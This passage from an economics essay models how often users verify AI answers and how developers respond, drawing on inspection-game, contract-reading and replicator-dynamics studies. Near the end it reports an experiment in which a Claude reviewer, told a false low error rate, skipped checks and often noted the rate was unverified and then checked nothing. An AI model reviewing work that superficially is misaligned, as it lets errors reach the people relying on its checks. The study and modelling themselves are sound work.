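The calculation assumes that neither the penalty nor the effort saving depends on n. If both grew in proportion to the number of users, D would still be 22 percent. If only the penalty grew, because everyone who heard about an error might leave, then with a hundred users a 0.2 percent chance that somebody checks would be enough to deter low effort, and errors would return to about 2 percent. Users do much worse if only the effort saving grows. Suppose the developer saves 2 cents on each copy of an answer but loses only $1 when someone catches the error. With five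 users, low effort saves 10 cents and adds at most 9 cents in penalties. The developer then always chooses low effort, and users again play the game with a fixed error rate of 10 percent.

Warnings also have to arrive in time to help other users. If they don't, users have no reason to rely on each other and the error rate returns to 2 percent, but each check protects only the person who makes it.

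Users must also report what they find. Someone who catches an error avoids a $50 loss but gains nothing by telling others. If only half of those who caught an error reported it, and the developer lost nothing from the unreported catches, each user in a large group would have to check about twice as often to keep errors at 2.6 percent.

The assumption that users are identical matters most. Suppose instead that their checking thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 10 percent, as in the earlier example. The error rate there was 2.2 percent, with one user per answer. If two such users share an answer, the rate falls to 1.3 percent. With three or more, the developer always chooses high effort and the rate is 1 percent. With a hundred, each user has about a 1.7 percent chance of being someone who checks, but there is an 83 percent chance that at least one does. A larger group is more likely to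 include someone who can check easily or would be badly hurt by an error, and that person's check protects everyone. So although free-riding raises errors when users are alike, sharing an answer can lower them when users differ widely.

### Farmers who watch each other

Weissing and Ostrom also studied irrigation games, in which farmers take turns drawing water and can watch each other for theft. A farmer who catches a thief also protects the neighbours' water, so each would prefer someone else to keep watch. Unlike an AI user, each farmer plays both roles in the game, sometimes watching for theft and sometimes being tempted to steal.

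*The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, a chapter published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), reports how irrigation systems in the Philippines dealt with this problem. Of the systems smaller than 50 hectares, 80 percent had no formal guards, compared with 55 percent of those between 50 and 100 hectares and 30 percent of larger ones. The chapter attributes this to larger groups having more need to organise their monitoring because they can rely less on volunteers. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but larger systems may also find guards easier to afford. Farmers often patrolled their own canals even where guards also patrolled them.

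Guards seem to help, though the evidence doesn't control for size. In a survey of mostly Asian systems, farmers routinely followed the rules in 13 of 14 farmer-owned systems with guards and in 5 of 11 without them. Guards hired by governments were less likely to punish violators than guards in farmer-owned systems, so hiring a guard isn't enough if the guard has little reason to act.

Some farmers don't need guards because they can watch each other with no extra effort. Where they take water in turn, the next farmer is already waiting at the canal and will notice if the current one runs over time. Similarly, a programmer who has to run AI-written code anyway checks it with no extra effort, at least for errors that make the code fail. If every shared answer had one such user, and that user always caught and reported errors, the developer would always choose high effort.

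Breen and Tavoni, in *Guards vs Vigilantes*, compare users who punish each other with guards paid through a tax on users. In their model, guards can prevent all overuse under a wider range of conditions than users can. But guards can also sustain an outcome where everyone overuses the resource and accepts the punishment. The running example has a similar outcome when the penalty is below 22 cents.

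### Can a few careful readers protect everyone?

Legal scholars have long debated a more optimistic view of shared checking. Few people read the standard contracts that come with products, but Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that those who do can protect the rest. If sellers can't tell readers from non-readers, and enough buyers would refuse to buy on bad terms, competition leads sellers to offer good terms to everyone. Lawyers call this the "informed minority" argument, and courts and scholars have used it to oppose regulating these contracts. In one of Schwartz and Wilde's examples, the minority has to be 20 to 30 percent of buyers.

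Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tested whether such a minority exists. They tracked the web browsing of 45,091 US households in January 2007 on the sites of 66 software companies where shoppers could open the licence agreement but didn't have to. Between 0.05 and 0.17 percent of shoppers at companies that charged for software opened it, depending on how the researchers defined a shopper. Half of those visits lasted less than about 30 seconds, though an average agreement would take 8 to 10 minutes to read. Shoppers almost never looked up licence terms on review sites either.

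The researchers then estimated what share of buyers would have to read the agreement to change a seller's behaviour. They put the cost of a year of free support, one of the most valuable terms, at about 20 percent of the product's price. Even if every reader refused to buy without it, a seller would gain by offering it only if at least 20 percent of buyers were readers. The estimate is rough, but the observed share of readers was more than a hundred times smaller. The published version, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), covers 90 companies and again finds that only one or two shoppers in a thousand open the agreement.

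Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* also found that people who read a licence were just as likely to buy the product when its terms were one-sided, so even the few readers put little pressure on sellers. Displaying the licence more prominently hardly increased reading.

These reading rates are close to the 0.25 percent at which each of a hundred users checks in the example above. The developer in that example still has a reason to make some effort, because a single user who catches an error imposes the full penalty for an answer that all hundred share. A software seller, by contrast, loses only one sale when a reader walks away, while it saves money on every copy it sells with bad terms.

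A discovery can harm a company much more if it becomes public. In February 2009, a consumer website reported that Facebook had changed its terms of use to its users' disadvantage. Major news outlets covered the story, and Facebook changed the terms again. Bakos and colleagues cite this as a way very few readers can discipline a company, but they doubt that it works for the many software sellers too obscure to make the news. The same limit would apply to AI. A false statement in a widely seen summary may attract attention, while an error in one person's private conversation probably won't.

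### Is verification a public good?

People can benefit from a public good without paying for it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that much of what goes into verifying AI output is a public good. Test suites, tools and records of past failures help firms that didn't pay for them, so the market provides too few. Firms may also keep their records of failures to themselves, leaving others to repeat the same errors. Catalini and colleagues therefore want governments to fund shared data and independent auditors.

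The example with a hundred identical users supports the main claim. Checking every answer once would cost each user one cent and catch every error. In equilibrium, each user loses $1 instead. The developer's response doesn't remove this shortfall, but it changes which remedies work.

Suppose a public auditor checks a random 10 percent of answers and warns everyone in time. The chance that at least one user checks then falls from 22 to about 14 percent. Because public checks replace private ones, the chance that either the auditor or a user checks stays at 22 percent, and the error rate stays at about 2.6 percent. If the auditor instead checks slightly more than 22 percent of answers, the developer always chooses high effort, users stop checking, and their average loss falls to 39 cents. A public programme may therefore achieve nothing unless it is large enough. The change would be less abrupt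 if accuracy were graded or users differed.

Public tools that make checking cheaper don't have to reach such a threshold. If they lowered the cost of a check to 75 cents, the error rate would fall to 1.9 percent, but checking would not increase, as with a lone user. A government that judged the tools by whether checking increased would wrongly conclude that they had failed.

Catalini and colleagues also want firms that deploy AI to pay for the harm it causes, including harm to outsiders. A firm that relies on another company's AI is a user in the running example, so liability would raise its loss from an uncaught error. Raising that loss from $50 to $75 would lower the error rate to 1.7 percent.

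They warn against using AI to check AI, because both may have the same blind spots. This problem is worse when many users rely on the same answer. Suppose a hundred users each have a tool that catches half of all errors. If the tools miss different errors, one user can catch what another missed, and the equilibrium error rate is 5.1 percent. If the tools all miss the same errors, a second check adds nothing, and the rate rises to 7.2 percent.

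## What happens to checking as AI becomes more accurate?

The running example has kept its two error rates fixed, at 1 percent under high effort and 10 percent under low effort. Better AI would lower these rates, or make the lower one cheaper for the developer to reach. Whether users then check less depends on which part of the AI improves, because the checking rate depends on how tempting low effort is to the developer. The figures below for the running example are calculated from the model, not measured.

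### What exactly improves

Suppose high effort becomes cheaper, perhaps because the price of computation falls, and the effort saving g drops from 2 cents to 1. Checking then halves from 22 to 11 percent and errors stay at 2 percent, the same effect as doubling the penalty.

If the effort saving fell almost to zero, checking would nearly disappear while 2 percent of answers were still wrong. But if even 5 percent of the errors in unchecked answers were discovered and cost the developer the usual $1, the developer would choose high effort without any checking once the effort saving fell below 0.45 cents. Only 1 percent of answers would then be wrong.

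Making high effort more accurate changes very little. If its error rate falls from 1 to 0.5 percent, users check 21 percent of answers instead of 22. The overall error rate stays at 2 percent because the developer chooses low effort more often, on 16 percent of answers instead of 11. Even if high effort never produced an error, users would check 20 percent of answers and the overall error rate would still be 2 percent.

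Checking changes most when low effort becomes more accurate, as when a developer's cheap model becomes as good as its best model used to be. At first, users check more. If the low-effort error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, low effort adds four errors per hundred answers compared with high effort, instead of nine. Each check is then less likely to lead to a penalty for the developer, so users have to check 50 percent of answers to deter low effort. If the error rate falls to 3 percent, they have to check every answer.

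When low effort leaves between 2 and 3 percent of answers wrong, the developer always chooses it, because even universal checking doesn't deter it. Users check every answer, since checking is worthwhile when more than 2 percent are wrong. Below 2 percent, checking is no longer worthwhile and users stop completely. The developer then faces no penalties and has no reason to do better.

The rise in checking depends on the effort saving staying at 2 cents. If both error rates halved and the saving stayed the same, checking would double from 22 to 44 percent of answers. If the saving instead shrank in proportion to the gap between the two error rates, users would keep checking 22 percent until the low-effort error rate fell to 2 percent, and then stop.

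Checking also doesn't rise when the developer can choose any error rate. With the cost curve used earlier, if every level of accuracy became ten times cheaper, identical users would check 2.5 percent of answers instead of 25 percent, and the error rate would stay at 2 percent.

### When users differ

As low effort becomes more accurate, identical users all stop checking at the same point. If users' checking thresholds range evenly from 0 to 10 percent, checking declines gradually. The table shows both cases.

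| Error rate under low effort | Identical users: checking, errors | Uncaught errors per million answers | Differing users: checking, errors | Uncaught errors per million answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22%, 2% | 15,600 | 22%, 2.2% | 17,300 |
| 5% | 50%, 2% | 10,000 | 50%, 5% | 25,000 |
| 3% | 100%, 2–3% | 0 | 30%, 3% | 21,000 |
| 2.5% | 100%, 2.5% | 0 | 25%, 2.5% | 18,800 |
| 1.5% | 0%, 1.5% | 15,000 | 15%, 1.5% | 12,800 |

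When users differ, checking peaks at 50 percent, when low effort has an error rate of 5 percent. As low effort becomes more accurate up to that point, the overall error rate rises from 2.2 to 5 percent, because more checking is then needed to make the developer give up low effort, and more users check only if more answers are wrong. After the peak, the developer always chooses low effort, so further improvements in low-effort accuracy reduce the overall error rate.

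If an uncaught error costs every user $50, the average cost per answer rises from $0.99 to a peak of $1.88, then falls to $0.69 at an error rate of 1.5 percent. Users are better off than at the start only once the error rate under low effort falls below 2.2 percent.

Here too, the effect depends on the developer having only two effort levels. If users differ but the developer can choose any error rate, making accuracy ten times cheaper lowers errors from 2.15 to 1 percent, and checking falls from 21.5 to 10 percent because the answers are more accurate.

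### A cheap version that is good enough

*Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem between a buyer and a seller of AI models. The seller may deliver a worse model than the buyer ordered, but the buyer can test it before paying. In the paper's example, a basic model costs 9 and is worth 11 to the buyer, a better one costs 10 and is worth 1,000, and a test costs 0.0001.

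A buyer who orders the better model and receives the basic one still gains 1, so would accept it even if a test exposed the switch. The buyer therefore never tests, and the seller always delivers the basic model. The buyer's best option is to order the basic model openly and gain 2, although an honest sale of the better one would bring 990. Li and colleagues call this a trading trap. If the basic model were worth only 9, the buyer would reject it rather than pay 10, and a test could be worth its cost. So the trap appears when the basic model becomes good enough to keep. It also depends on the buyer getting nothing after rejecting a model. A buyer who could get a refund and buy the better model elsewhere would have a reason to test.

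When tests are worthwhile, Li and colleagues find a mixed equilibrium in which the rate of testing depends on how well a test distinguishes the two models. Suppose the better model costs the seller 3 and the basic one 1, the price is 10, and the better model always passes. If the basic model fails nine tests in ten, their formula gives a testing rate of 25 percent. If it fails only half the time, the rate rises to 44 percent. As in the running example, buyers have to test more often as the basic model gets closer to the better one.

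### When the developer doesn't react

The result is different if the AI's error rate doesn't depend on how much users check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who receives an AI draft and decides how many minutes to spend checking it. The draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within t minutes is

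1 − exp(−t/κ).

Repairing an error that the worker finds takes R minutes, while an error that escapes costs c minutes later on. After t minutes of checking, a share q × exp(−t/κ) of drafts still contain an undiscovered error. One more minute finds a fraction 1/κ of those errors and saves c − R minutes for each. It is worth spending as long as the remaining share is above

q† = κ / (c − R).

A worker who knows the error rate therefore checks for

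t = κ × ln(q / q†)

minutes if q is above q†, and not at all if it is below. The share of drafts with an escaped error is whichever is smaller, q or q†.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error wastes ten hours, so q† is about 0.85 percent. The formulas then give the following results.

| Drafts with an error | Checking time per draft | Drafts with an escaped error |
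|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

As long as the worker still checks, checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold reduction in errors saves 11.5 minutes. While this holds, better AI makes the work faster but doesn't make the finished product more accurate, because the worker always stops checking at the same remaining risk, q†. Making errors easier to find does make the product more accurate, because it lowers κ, which lowers q†.

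These conclusions depend on how checking works. Lijo reports that the logarithmic rule fails if the chance of finding an error follows a different curve over time. If the worker stops after finding one error, somewhat fewer errors go uncaught when drafts are bad (0.6 percent at an error rate of 30 percent) than when they are good (0.84 percent at an error rate of 2 percent).

The results change again if Lijo's worker faces the developer in the running example, who chooses high effort as long as the worker catches enough errors to deter low effort. When low effort has an error rate of 10 percent, the worker needs to check for only 1.3 minutes, compared with 12.3 minutes if the error rate were fixed at 10 percent. Checking time rises to 3.5 minutes as the low-effort rate falls to 5 percent, and peaks at about 7 minutes when that rate is about 3.6 percent. It then starts to fall, following the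 logarithmic rule. A fall in checking time as AI improves would therefore fit Lijo's model throughout, but would fit the inspection game with two effort levels only once the low-effort rate was below about 3.6 percent. These figures don't show how quickly either side would reach these levels.

### Rare errors and misplaced trust

The rule also assumes that an error takes just as long to find when errors are rare. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human supervision of AI in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so very accurate output can be harder to verify. In the running example, if users caught only 60 percent of errors once errors became rare, checking would be worthwhile only at an error rate above 3.3 percent. Users would then stop checking at 3 percent, a rate at which they would still check every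 answer if they caught every error.

Users may also think the AI is better than it is. In Lijo's model, someone who believes the error rate is m times lower than it really is, but still does some checking, loses

κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per draft, counting the later cost of escaped errors. Overestimating the AI tenfold appears to save about 12 minutes, because the worker checks less and has fewer repairs to make, but it really costs 33.5 minutes. Underestimating it tenfold costs only 7 minutes. So it is safer to trust an AI too little than to trust it too much by the same factor.

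Users have to check many outputs to find out when they can stop checking. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below q†, a worker needs roughly 3/q† drafts in a row without an error, or 352 in Lijo's example. A user in the running example would need 149 correct answers in a row to be equally confident that the rate is below 2 percent. Even then, the user would know only the past error rate, since the developer could reduce its effort once the checks ended.

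### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed short briefs containing nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. It could look up the true figures one at a time. It was told that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error would waste ten hours. Looking up all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes, and would save time on average if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs.

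In 120 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. The reviewer checked more on average when that rate was higher, as the model predicts. But the logarithmic rule predicts a gradual increase, and in 96 percent of reviews the reviewer looked up either none of the nine figures or all of them. At an error rate of 2 percent, it looked up none in three-quarters of reviews. At 5 percent, it looked up all nine in just over half, and from 10 percent upwards it always did. This is closer to the running example, in which a user either checks an answer or doesn't.

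The reviewer had some reason to check only part of a brief. When Lijo limited the reviewer to one lookup, it still caught about a third of the planted errors. He estimated that at error rates of 2 and 5 percent, one lookup would have been slightly better than no lookups or nine.

In another part of the experiment, 30 percent of 40 briefs contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3 percent. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it knew the true rate, and 22.5 percent of the finished briefs contained an error, compared with none when it knew the true rate. By the figures in its instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later losses. An instruction to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

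This is good evidence that giving this reviewer a false error rate can make it careless. It is much weaker evidence about how people check, because the experiment used a single model and gave it the costs explicitly. The experiment also doesn't test whether the share of escaped errors stays constant as AI improves. Nine lookups revealed every planted error, so no errors escaped in the reviews where the reviewer was given a true error rate of 10 percent or more. Lijo also prepared the paper and ran the experiment with substantial help from Claude, the family of models he was testing.

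### Ignoring, checking or trusting

In the cases so far, users always use the AI. If they can also choose not to, some may start using it and checking its answers as it becomes more accurate, then stop checking once they trust it.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, studies readers of research papers who can ignore a paper, check it and use it only if it is correct, or trust it without checking. They know how likely each author is to be right. In the terms of the running example, let p be the chance that an answer is right and B its value to the user when it is. Ignoring it brings nothing, checking brings p × B − k on average, and trusting brings p × B − (1 − p) × L. The user should therefore

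- ignore the answer if p is below k/B,
- trust it if p is at least 1 − k/L,
- check it if p lies between the two.

Suppose a correct answer is worth $5, a check costs $1, and an error causes a $50 loss. The user ignores an AI that is right less than 20 percent of the time, trusts one that is right at least 98 percent of the time, and checks anything in between. The upper limit corresponds to the familiar checking threshold, an error rate of 2 percent. If a correct answer is worth only $1, checking is never worthwhile, and the user switches directly from ignoring the AI to trusting it once its accuracy passes about 98 percent.

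By making writing easier, AI can also narrow the range of accuracy in which readers check. In Kuhle's model, authors write more papers as writing becomes easier, but readers have a fixed amount of attention, so each check takes attention away from more alternatives. If this raised the effective cost of a check from $1 to $3 in the example above, users would check only answers with a 60 to 94 percent chance of being right, ignoring those below that range and trusting those above it. Above about $4.55, they would check nothing and trust any source that is right more than 91 percent of the time. The range widens again only if AI reduces the attention needed for a check proportionally faster than it reduces the effort of writing.

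This model treats each author's reliability as fixed, so it doesn't show whether authors would become careless once readers stopped checking. As evidence that reputation matters, Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23 percent of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it listed only its Nobel laureate co-author, compared with 65 percent when it listed only a junior one. The experiment shows that reputation affects referees' verdicts, but not that they read the laureate's version less carefully.

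*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. Small differences in ability can cause abrupt switches between these options. A better AI can also make the results worse for the employer, because the worker makes the effort but bears only part of the loss from a failure.

Their illustrative figures show how this can happen. Suppose the worker succeeds at 75 percent of tasks, can't detect AI errors at all, and spends effort worth 1 unit when doing a task alone. If the AI succeeds at 65 percent of tasks, the worker would lose 1.4 units from extra failures by using it, so the worker does the task alone. If the AI improves to 70 percent, the worker would lose only 0.7 units, so the worker hands the task over. The employer values success more highly and loses 1.3 units from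 the extra failures, while gaining only 0.3 from the worker's reduced effort. The employer benefits only once the AI succeeds at about 74 percent of tasks.

Huang and colleagues also fit their model to data on one clinician reading chest X-rays. With AI help, the clinician took about a third less time per case but was fully correct in 15 of 38 cases, compared with 17 when working alone. The two-case difference could easily be due to chance, and Huang and colleagues use the example only to show how the model's values could be estimated from data.

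### When less checking is a saving and when it is a loss

Less checking is a saving for users if their cost per answer also falls and they know the true error rate. When the error rate under low effort is 1.5 percent, identical users check nothing and lose 75 cents per answer, down from $1.00. When high effort becomes cheaper for the developer, users check half as much but still lose $1.00 per answer, so only the developer gains.

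The outcome may look worse if errors also harm other people. Suppose users are identical and the low-effort error rate falls from 2.1 to 1.9 percent. Users go from checking every answer to checking none, which saves them 5 cents per answer and the developer 2.1 cents in penalties, or $71,000 in total for a million answers. But uncaught errors rise from zero to 19,000. If each one did more than about $3.70 of harm to outsiders, such as patients or clients, the improvement in accuracy would do more harm than good.

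Users can also stop checking too early for their own good. At a low-effort error rate of 1.9 percent, high effort would cost the developer 2 cents more per answer and save each user 45 cents. In the game, the developer has no reason to use high effort, because nobody checks and so it faces no penalty. Showing users the error rate wouldn't solve this, since they wouldn't check at either the low-effort or the high-effort rate. To give the developer a reason, users would have to pay more for better answers or switch to a more accurate rival.

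Users can also safely check less if someone else has already checked the answer. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a market in which firms buy answers from AI models, check them and resell them. In its numerical example, firms can use a cheap model that is wrong 20 percent of the time or a more expensive one that is wrong 13 percent of the time. Firms pay for the more accurate model only if more than about a quarter of customers have a lot to lose from errors. Otherwise, they use the cheap model and make up for its errors by checking more.

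This works only because customers in the model notice every error and leave for good. Iyidogan and Ozkes find that firms do no checking if future business is worth nothing to them. Customers who stopped checking because they assumed the firm had done it would then have no protection.

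## Do checking and accuracy settle down or keep cycling?

Checking and errors could settle at their equilibrium rates, but they may never reach them. Users and developers each react to the other's recent behavior, and those reactions take time, so a change on one side can overshoot before the other side's response corrects it.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the running example is at its mixed equilibrium, with identical users checking 22 percent of answers and errors at 2 percent, and the penalty for a caught error then doubles from $1 to $2. The equilibrium checking rate falls to 11 percent, but users don't know this and keep checking at the old rate. Low effort now costs the developer more than it saves, so accuracy improves. Once errors fall below 2 percent, a check costs users more than it saves, so they check less. When checking falls below 11 percent, high effort costs the developer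 more than it saves, and errors rise. Users start checking more only after errors pass 2 percent again, and errors keep rising until checking is back above 11 percent.

| Stage | Checking rate | Error rate | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty doubles | 22% | 2.0% | The developer makes more effort |
| Errors at their lowest | 11% | 1.2% | Users keep relaxing and effort stops paying |
| Checking at its lowest | 4% | 2.0% | Errors keep rising and users check more |
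| Errors at their highest | 11% | 3.5% | Users keep checking more and effort pays again |
| Back at the start | 22% | 2.0% | The cycle repeats |

Someone who evaluated the higher penalty at the second stage would find that it had cut errors by almost 40 percent, but at the fourth stage it would seem to have made errors much more common. Tsebelis accepted that a penalty might reduce crime until the police adjusted, and these stages show how that could happen.

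### Why the rates circle the equilibrium

The figures in the table come from the replicator equations, a standard model in which options that earn more spread as people copy them. For the low-effort rate x and the checking rate y, the equations are

dx/dt = s_D × x × (1 − x) × (g − y × (e_L − e_H) × F),

dy/dt = s_U × y × (1 − y) × (e × L − k).

The last bracket in the first equation is the developer's gain from low effort, and the last bracket in the second is the users' gain from checking. The factors x × (1 − x) and y × (1 − y) make change slow when almost everyone behaves alike, because there are then few people to copy or few left to convert. The constants s_D and s_U set how fast each side reacts. In the table, s_D is 50 times s_U because the developer stands to gain only cents per answer, while users stand to gain dollars. The first equation can describe many developers copying their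 more profitable rivals, or one developer gradually shifting towards whatever is more profitable.

With the penalty at $2, the brackets become 0.02 − 0.18y and 4.5x − 0.5. As x and y change, the quantity

s_D × (0.02 × ln y + 0.16 × ln(1 − y)) + s_U × (0.5 × ln x + 4 × ln(1 − x))

stays constant. It has its highest value at the mixed equilibrium, so a path that starts anywhere else can never reach that point, just as a walker who keeps to one contour line never reaches the top of the hill.

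Over a full cycle, the error and checking rates still average their equilibrium values. The second equation implies that the logarithm of y/(1 − y) changes at the rate s_U × (e × L − k). This logarithm returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so e × L − k must average zero, and the error rate averages k/L, or 2 percent. By the same reasoning, checking averages 11 percent. Users' average cost is also the same as at equilibrium, $1.00 per answer, if they ask questions at a constant rate. Penalties therefore still have no lasting effect on errors when the rates cycle.

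Andreozzi (2002), in *Oscillations in the Enforcement of Law*, found the same for law enforcement. Violations averaged their equilibrium rate under a family of rules that make strategies with higher payoffs spread, even when some players always chose the option whose worst possible outcome was least bad.

Ishikawa and Fontanari call the loops in their own version "stable limit cycles". That term normally means a single loop that attracts nearby paths, but their calculations show a neutral centre surrounded by closed loops, one for each starting point. If something disturbs the rates, they follow a different loop from then on, without returning to the old one or moving in towards the equilibrium.

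### What makes the swings shrink or grow

Small changes to the model make the swings in a neutral loop die out or grow. Differences between users make them die out. Suppose users' checking thresholds range evenly from 0 to 10 percent and the checking rate responds to what the next user in line would gain from a check. After the penalty doubles, checking settles at 11 percent and errors at 1.1 percent, with hardly any overshoot. If checking costs range only from 95 cents to $1.05, each small swing is about 5 percent smaller than the last, so the cycle lasts a long time.

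Delays make the swings in checking and accuracy grow. If identical users react to a past error rate, they keep cutting back on checking after errors have started to rise. A delay of one-twentieth of a cycle makes small swings about 2.6 times as large with each cycle.

The size of the swings also depends on which side reacts faster. If users reacted ten times more slowly than in the table, errors would peak at 7.5 percent instead of 3.5 percent, because low effort would have longer to spread before enough users started checking. If the developer reacted ten times more slowly, errors would peak at 2.4 percent. Average errors would be 2 percent in every case.

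It isn't obvious whether users or developers adjust faster in practice. People can change their habits in weeks, whereas a developer may need months to train a new model, which suggests that swings in checking and accuracy would be small. But a developer can cut effort much faster, for example by sending questions to a smaller model. Users who have stopped checking will often not notice that errors have returned until one does visible damage. If developers cut effort quickly and users notice late, errors could build up for a long time.

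### When chance ends the cycle

In a finite population, a strategy can disappear by chance while it is rare. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with half of the citizens initially offending and half of the inspectors initially inspecting. Players changed strategy only by copying their peers, so every simulation eventually ended with all citizens behaving alike and all inspectors behaving alike.

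Penalties again affected crime in these simulations. Crime almost always died out when the penalty was very high or barely above the gain from crime, and was most likely to take over at penalties in between. Very high penalties produce cycles that pass close to zero crime, where a small chance fluctuation can remove the last offenders. When the penalty is barely above the gain, almost every inspector has to inspect to deter crime, so the cycle passes close to universal inspection. If chance then removes the last inspector who doesn't inspect, crime brings a net loss and disappears.

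Penalties stopped mattering when citizens vastly outnumbered inspectors. Inspectors then changed strategy much faster than citizens, and the outcome depended on how common crime was at the start. If crime was too rare to make inspecting worthwhile, all the inspectors soon stopped inspecting, and every citizen then turned to crime. If it was common enough, all the inspectors inspected and crime disappeared.

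If AI users change their habits faster than developers change their systems, an AI that starts out accurate could similarly lead all its users to stop checking before the developer reacts. They would stop permanently only if nobody ever experimented. In the running example, a user who tried checking when 10 percent of answers were wrong would gain $4 per answer on average, and others could copy that user. Very high penalties wouldn't permanently eliminate low effort either, because a developer could try it again after every rival had stopped.

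### An inspector who looks ahead

The replicator equations assume that users respond only to current payoffs. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2010) considers a single inspector who plans ahead and faces a population of offenders who don't. This inspector does as well as one who can commit to an inspection rate. A patient customer large enough to influence the developer might therefore get the benefits of commitment without announcing anything. It would keep checking because it foresees that errors would return if it stopped.

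But looking ahead doesn't guarantee better accuracy in every version of the game. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Andreozzi (2008) warns that a forward-looking inspector may tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one.

### Five kinds of user

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to AI. It defines trust as checking less often, which a researcher could measure by watching what people do. In its model, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds. The developer provides either a safe system or an unsafe one throughout, and the user follows one of five strategies. The table gives the user's average payoff per round for the paper's main set of figures, where m is the cost of one check.

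| Strategy | What the user does | With a safe developer | With an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | Uses the system and never checks | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never adopt | Stays away | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Checks every round and uses the system only if it was safe last time | 4 − m | −0.08 − m |
| Trust after evidence | Plays tit-for-tat until three safe rounds in a row, then always uses the system and checks a quarter of the time | 4 − 0.475m | −0.08 − m |
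| Distrust after evidence | Plays tit-for-tat until three unsafe rounds in a row, then stays away and checks a quarter of the time | 4 − m | −0.08 − 0.475m |

A developer earns 4 per round when a user adopts its system. Safety costs 0.5 per round, while an unsafe developer pays an institutional penalty of 0.1 each round someone uses its system. An unsafe developer therefore earns 3.9 per round from a user who always adopts, compared with 3.5 for a safe one. The unsafe developer averages only 0.39 per round from any of the three kinds of user who check, because they leave after the first round. If everyone else always adopts, safety becomes more profitable once about 11 percent of users are of these three kinds.

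Bashir and colleagues ran the replicator equations from equal shares of every strategy. When the monitoring cost was low, developers quickly became safe, and distrust after evidence became the most common strategy among users. At a monitoring cost of 0.5, the shares kept cycling. Users increasingly adopted without checking, developers became unsafe, more vigilant users spread, and developers became safe again. At a cost of 1, users who always adopted took over at first, and developers exploited them. Users then stopped adopting altogether, while developers stayed unsafe.

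The last result occurs because, when a check lowers the user's payoff by 1, checking isn't worthwhile even against an unsafe developer. Tit-for-tat then yields −1.08, which is worse than the −0.8 from trusting the developer blindly.

The safe outcome when checks take little effort may not last either. If checking takes any effort, users who always adopt do slightly better against safe developers than users who check, so their share should slowly grow until developers again gain more from unsafe systems. The paper's stability analysis supports this, because it has no stable state in which safe developers face only users who check. Developers can still stay safe for a long time when checking takes little effort, since users then gain little by not checking.

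### Three places to end up

Bashir and colleagues identify three simple long-run regimes. A regime in which systems are unsafe and nobody adopts them is stable whenever an unsafe system harms its users. Widespread adoption of unsafe systems is stable if they still benefit users somewhat and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. Widespread adoption of safe systems is stable only if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

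A strong penalty therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If unsafe systems are harmful, the regime in which nobody adopts the systems remains stable however high the penalty is, because a developer without users faces no penalty and gains nothing from spending on safety. The market's starting point then determines which regime it reaches.

Bashir and colleagues conclude that users should always keep up some monitoring. In their equations, monitoring matters mainly when the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety, as in the runs described above. Unsafe developers are penalized whether or not users check, so a penalty above 0.5 makes safety the better choice even if every user trusts blindly. In the running example, by contrast, no penalty deters unsafe development unless users check.

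A fixed penalty also depends on someone reliably imposing it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) included regulators who could save money by not enforcing the rules. In its basic model, regulators always gained by not enforcing them, however severe the punishment for unsafe developers. Enforcement could improve if regulators were rewarded for catching unsafe developers, or if users withheld their trust when regulators had a bad reputation.

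The model also leaves out the feedback loop in which a developer behaves well until users relax and then cuts effort. Because each developer is either safe or unsafe for all ten rounds, three safe rounds prove that the rest will be safe. Real users don't have that assurance, so the model probably makes relaxing after a few good results look safer than it is.

### Learning from experience instead of copying

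Bashir and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 100 developers who learned by trial and error from their own payoffs (Q-learning). Each kept a running estimate of what every strategy earned and usually chose the best, but picked at random 1 percent of the time. Safety was more robust than in the copying model, surviving at a monitoring cost of 1 because some users kept using the trust-after-evidence strategy. At a cost of 1.5, more developers became unsafe, and at 2, most users stopped adopting and developers became unsafe.

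More experimentation kept more developers safe. When users and developers chose at random 10 percent of the time, 56 percent of developers were still safe at a monitoring cost of 2, although most users always adopted. At that rate, about 6 percent of users would be following one of the three checking strategies by chance alone, roughly half of the 11 percent needed to make safety worthwhile for developers. Faster learning reduced safety because users stopped checking sooner. With fast learning and very little experimentation, all developers became unsafe at a monitoring cost of 1.

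This suggests that a small amount of checking could prevent the collapse if it continues even when it isn't worth the effort, as with random audits or old habits.

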